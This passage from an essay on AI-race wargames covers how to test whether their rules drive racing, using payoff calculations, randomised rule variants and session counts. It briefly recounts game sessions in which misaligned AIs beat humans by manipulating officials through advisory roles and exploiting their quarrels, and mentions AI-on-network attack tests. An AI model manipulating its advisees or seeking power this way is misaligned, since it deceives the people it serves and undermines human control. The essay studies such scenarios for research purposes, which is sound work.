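| One safe system protects everyone | 70% | 97% |

The players behave identically in all three versions, but the lesson about competition changes. If any failure is fatal, players should conclude that only one company ought to deploy, and perhaps none. If all companies share one result, the number of companies makes no difference, and safety research at any of them helps everyone. If one safe system protects everybody, relying on a single company is dangerous, so players might end up wanting more competition.

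Racing could also make each system less likely to be safe. When one safe system is enough, the benefit of having three can offset a large drop. Each system's chance of being safe could fall from 70% to about 33% before three hurried companies did worse than one careful company. If the three systems are either all safe or all unsafe, any drop makes the race worse than the single careful company.

To find out whether AI systems fail together, researchers could give models from rival companies the same safety tests. If the models mostly fail the same tests, possibly because their developers use similar methods and data, the shared result is more realistic. Separate rolls make more sense if finding a flaw in one model does little to help predict flaws in the others.

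Whether a safe system could protect everyone depends on the balance between attack and defence. Researchers could set one AI to attack a realistic copy of a company's network and another of similar ability to defend it. The results would favour the protective rule if the defender usually noticed attacks in time and limited the damage, and the fatal rule if a single successful attack did irreversible harm. A defender would also have to be running before the attack begins, so a safe system that arrives a year late shouldn't count. Current models can provide only indirect evidence about much more capable ones, so facilitators should probably treat the choice of rule as open.

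Reality may also fall between these rules. If the systems are equally likely to fail together or independently, and any failure is fatal, three deployers get a good ending 52% of the time. Designers could run that version too, but it would help players more to see how much changing the assumption changes that percentage.

### Calculating whether players have reason to race

The arithmetic above takes the players' decisions as fixed. Designers can also calculate how a contrary assumption would change the decisions of players who want the best result for their side.

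A philosophy teacher does this in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. Winning the race safely is worth *W*, losing it costs the same amount, and a catastrophe costs both sides *D*. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds while its rival pauses gains *W* if the AI is safe and loses *D* if it isn't. With a probability *p* of catastrophe, building pays only if

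(1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *D*, or *p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, a side prefers to pause alongside its rival only when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 50%. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. Above the threshold, the situation is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. The difficulty is then verification, because neither side wants to cheat but each needs to know that the other isn't cheating.

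Commenters on the post questioned the values. One suggested that a leader might see fast progress as a way to avoid dying of old age, which would make winning worth much more. The teacher replied that government leaders mostly aren't thinking about that. A game could include both kinds of leader to compare what they do.

The post also assumes that the first superintelligence controls all later ones, so the loser's AI can do no harm. The teacher acknowledges in a reply that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, mutual pausing might become the only stable outcome over a range of high risks. A rule that makes every unsafe system fatal therefore makes a race more dangerous but also gives players a stronger reason to avoid one. If they race anyway, designers should check whether another rule encourages it, such as one that lets teams win only by deploying.

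Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), starting from assumptions that might lead the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that under these assumptions a race raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. They describe the result as a trust dilemma and consider cooperation strategically sound.

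*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that reducing the danger in the rules could backfire for critics of race games. Root begins with a simple game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both countries choose sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when he adds growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals.

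A critic who thinks AI is fairly safe might therefore write rules under which players race more often but their races end well. Organizers will miss this unless they record racing and catastrophe separately. Root's result for repeated play is also a reason to be careful about blaming races on the finishing time. A game that continues after a betrayal lets players retaliate, but that doesn't necessarily make them cooperate.

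### Playing both versions

Calculations assume that players understand their interests and act on them, but players sometimes don't. So designers have to playtest the versions of the game that still matter once the calculations are done.

Before the first session, the designers and critics each write down how often they expect a race under each version. The designers might predict races in 90% of sessions even if teams can win by waiting, while the critics predict 50%. Without written predictions, either side could explain away almost any result.

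Organizers also have to agree on what counts as a race. A team is racing if it moves faster than it would if its rivals weren't doing the same, so organizers need to know how fast it would otherwise go. They could ask each team privately, every turn, what it would do if the others stopped. A session would count as a race if at least two teams said they would slow down but kept going at full speed.

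Players in both versions should get the same briefing, apart from the rule under test. If only the contrary version opens with a talk about the value of treaties, nobody will know whether the talk or the rule made the treaties last. Organizers should assign groups to versions at random, so that the cautious groups don't all end up with the same rules.

Other wargamers already run experiments like this. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a cyber conflict game by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano in which each player receives one of four briefing packets. The packets differ in whether a cyberattack starts the crisis and whether the player can respond with one. In the US-China wargame reported in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), researchers randomly assigned each team an AI weapon system with high or low accuracy and a crew with more or less training.

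Designers should change each rule separately and then change them all together. Changing one rule may do very little if the others still encourage the same behavior. For example, players who are allowed to leave researchers idle still have a reason to use them if deploying AI is the only way to win. Letting players win by waiting may also do little if they must keep all their researchers busy. If races occurred in 90% of sessions under the original rules, 85% with either change alone, and 40% with both, a designer who tested only single changes would wrongly conclude that the rules hardly matter.

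Someone who doesn't share the builders' view should adjudicate at least some of the games. If a facilitator worried about AI ran every original game and an optimistic one ran every game with contrary assumptions, nobody could tell whether differences in outcomes came from the rules or the facilitators. Both facilitators should run both versions and agree beforehand on how to resolve common moves, such as a company takeover or a cyberattack.

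The facilitators have to know the rules, but other people involved in the test don't. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes a test of RAID, a system that predicts an enemy's moves. RAID supported the commander in some games, and four human experts did in others. Five experienced wargamers played the enemy without knowing which kind of support the commander had, and interviews afterwards showed that they couldn't tell. In an AI race game, organizers could remove mentions of the disputed rule from the session records and ask someone who doesn't know which version was played to decide whether the teams raced.

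The organizers then report which conclusions held in both versions. If companies lose their research to hackers either way but treaties collapse only in the original, then only the collapse depends on the disputed rules. This doesn't prove that theft is likely in the real world, because both sides may have made the same mistake, such as leaving out startups.

### Two sessions with a different cautious government

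Two sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise come fairly close to such a comparison. The humans won easily when the US government was the cautious and competent one, but the AIs won easily in "Optimal China", where China had that role instead.

The player who described both sessions attributed the difference to American bargaining power, which came partly from having more computing power. This is plausible, and it would matter a great deal to anyone deciding which government to persuade first.

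But the comparison is between single sessions with changed roles. If humans and AIs each won half of all sessions whatever the governments did, two sessions would still have different winners half the time. China's role also involved more than caution, since its player was supposed to find both American dominance of AI and the risk of human extinction unacceptable. The AI's goals were drawn at random, so a difference in those goals might have affected the ending too.

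A better test would run several sessions of each of four versions, all with the same starting position and the same goals for the AI. Both governments would be cautious in the first version, neither in the second, only the United States in the third, and only China in the fourth. If humans won mainly when the United States was cautious, the player's explanation would look much stronger. Organizers could also give China more computing power and see whether its proposals then succeeded.

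In the player's account of "Optimal China", the AIs gained a lot through persuasion even before they were better at it than any human, because important people needed AI advisers and the AIs exploited those people's quarrels. The player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive. Critics could test this assumption too, by writing a version in which officials often ignore their AI advisers or rival AIs expose each other's manipulation.

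A reader of the account objected that one to four AIs was too few. The reader expected thousands or millions of systems with different goals, because companies give the same model different instructions. A person involved in the game replied that the five largest groups of AIs had about 90% of the computing power, so a handful of players could represent them, and encouraged the reader to write a different scenario. A good one to try would be a version in which small users controlled half the computing power.

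The assumption that misaligned AIs will race towards more power is disputable. In another AI Futures session, all the AIs had goals that conflicted with human ones, yet they basically refused to start runaway self-improvement because they didn't expect to control the superintelligences they would create. A human player thought of that, so it's hardly evidence of what an AI would do, but critics could still use it to argue for a rule under which a dangerous AI sometimes slows the race down.

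### Comparing games by different builders

People outside the AI safety groups also build games about AI, and the rules of these games reveal assumptions that the safety groups may not notice in their own games. One example is *No Man's Land*, from Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in new technology. Danny Crichton designed it for a group of military officers, politicians and technology executives that met in February 2024. Mike Bloomberg, then chair of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, and his adviser Beth Kroman brought the group together.

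The story begins when a television comedian becomes president after promising to replace every federal employee with AI. Five of the eight players run competing American AI companies, and the other three play a congressional liaison, the budget director and a defence official. The players have to weigh commercial competition against cooperation, productivity against jobs, and safety research against better technology, among other things.

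No one plays China, so players can't sign or betray a treaty with Beijing, and the game can't produce the collapsing agreements that are common in Intelligence Rising. The companies also have different problems to solve. One has a founder with years of experience selling to the government, but developing AI is expensive and most of the money is in the private sector. According to Lux Capital's *Riskgaming*, the series the game belongs to, both personal and external incentives influence players' decisions.

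These rules reflect what an investor knows and cares about. Crichton based the game's economy on conversations with Lux Capital's staff and startup founders. The game's stated aim is to help players think about AI "as America seeks to secure its military and economic dominance", so a player who questions that goal may have as much trouble as someone who wants to stop AI has in other games.

Both games assume that AI improves quickly and that players must choose between safety and progress. If companies neglected safety in both, this shared trade-off would make the agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Critics could write a version in which the defence official pays extra for reliable AI. Safety would then help sales, and the companies might compete to test their systems best.

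The RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe differs even more. All the players advise the same president during a crisis, so there are no rival teams to race, and organizers can't compare how often the RAND exercise and Intelligence Rising produce racing. Games from different builders also differ in dozens of ways at once, so comparing them can suggest which rules to test but can't show which rules caused a result.

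### What can go wrong

A designer can easily write a contrary rule set that nobody believes in. Suppose the original game rewards a team for deploying AI, and the contrary version gives waiting teams so many points that deploying would make no sense. Players would stop racing, and the designers could say that only absurd rules prevent a race. Critics who write their own version could also make waiting too attractive, so they should explain where each number comes from. Both sides could then state the lowest and highest values they find reasonable, and the organizers could test the game at both ends of that range.

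The critics also have to disagree with the specific rule being tested. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 but thinks companies will race for it isn't the right person to rewrite the win conditions. A designer who picks a friendly critic from the same professional network may get a contrary version that keeps most of the original assumptions.

Players can act out the ending they expect. People who have read *AI 2027* know that the story involves a race and a theft by China, and may start hiding their research before anyone gives them a reason to. They would then race under both sets of rules, and the organizers might conclude that racing does not depend on the rules. Asking players beforehand how they think the session will end would help identify those with such expectations, and recruiting people who know little about AI would help reduce the problem.

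Organizers could also keep the rules and change the story. The players might run two fictional countries that are developing a powerful new source of energy, with the same payoffs, secrecy and risk of disaster. If these players cooperate while players of the AI version race, beliefs about AI explain at least part of the difference. If both groups race, the rules are a more likely cause. This test is suggestive at best, because players may behave differently if they care less about an imaginary country.

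A peaceful version may also be dull, and players who came expecting a crisis may start one when they have nothing else to do. A war in the game may then show only that the players were bored. Designers should therefore give them real work, such as negotiating inspections or deciding who pays for retraining.

### How many sessions it takes

The hardest problem is running enough sessions. If teams raced in 90% of sessions under the original rules and 50% under the contrary ones, researchers would need about 20 sessions of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing one rule would therefore take about 40 sessions, and Intelligence Rising had 43 in four years.

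This is a very large effect. If the contrary rule reduced racing only from 90% to 70%, researchers would need about 62 sessions of each version, or 124 in total. Running them at the pace of Intelligence Rising would take more than eleven years.

A small number of sessions can easily mislead. Suppose researchers play each version five times and see a race in all five games under the original rules but in only one under the contrary rules. That difference would be barely statistically significant, and it would not be significant if two of the games under the contrary rules had races.

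Running 40 four-hour sessions with eight players each also takes 1,280 hours of players' time. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten Intelligence Rising and that "it just doesn't work". An abbreviated game still takes about three hours.

Testing seven rules one at a time, and then all together, would require nine versions including the original, or 180 sessions at 20 per version. Researchers could instead run 40 sessions, choosing at random between the original and contrary form of each rule in every session. Each rule would then take its original form in about half the sessions and its contrary form in the rest, so every session would provide information about all seven. However, 40 sessions are too few to show reliably how the rules work in combination. With seven tests, there is also about a 30% chance that at least one rule will seem to matter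 when none does.

Language models could play thousands of sessions cheaply, but they may not play as people do. *Human vs. Machine* reports behavioural differences between expert humans and language models playing the same wargame. A model's training data may also include a lot of writing about AI races, in which case the model would bring the expected ending into the game, as a human player might. Simulated games are probably most useful for finding rules worth testing with people.

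Jensen and Valeriano got more than 250 people to play their cyber game partly by making it much simpler. Each player represents a fictional state facing an opponent that nobody plays. *Wargames as Data* acknowledges that this makes the game less realistic, since players don't respond to one another. An AI race game can't remove rivals entirely, but it can sometimes start partway through the race.

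Organizers could save the position from a real game just before the last turn and give it to dozens of new groups. Half the groups would play under the original rules, and in the other half, the players would share a win if they waited. Each group would need perhaps half an hour to read the position, negotiate and decide whether to deploy. These players wouldn't have spent four hours building trust or resentment, so the results wouldn't apply to a whole session. But the organizers would learn fairly quickly whether the rule about winning helps explain why no team in the 43 games delayed deployment for safety.

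Several organizations could share the work of longer tests. Ten groups that already run AI exercises could each hold four sessions, two under the original rules and two under the contrary ones. They could finish all 40 sessions within a year if they first agreed on the rules, the briefing and the definition of a race. Comparing the versions within each group would keep differences between facilitators from distorting the result.
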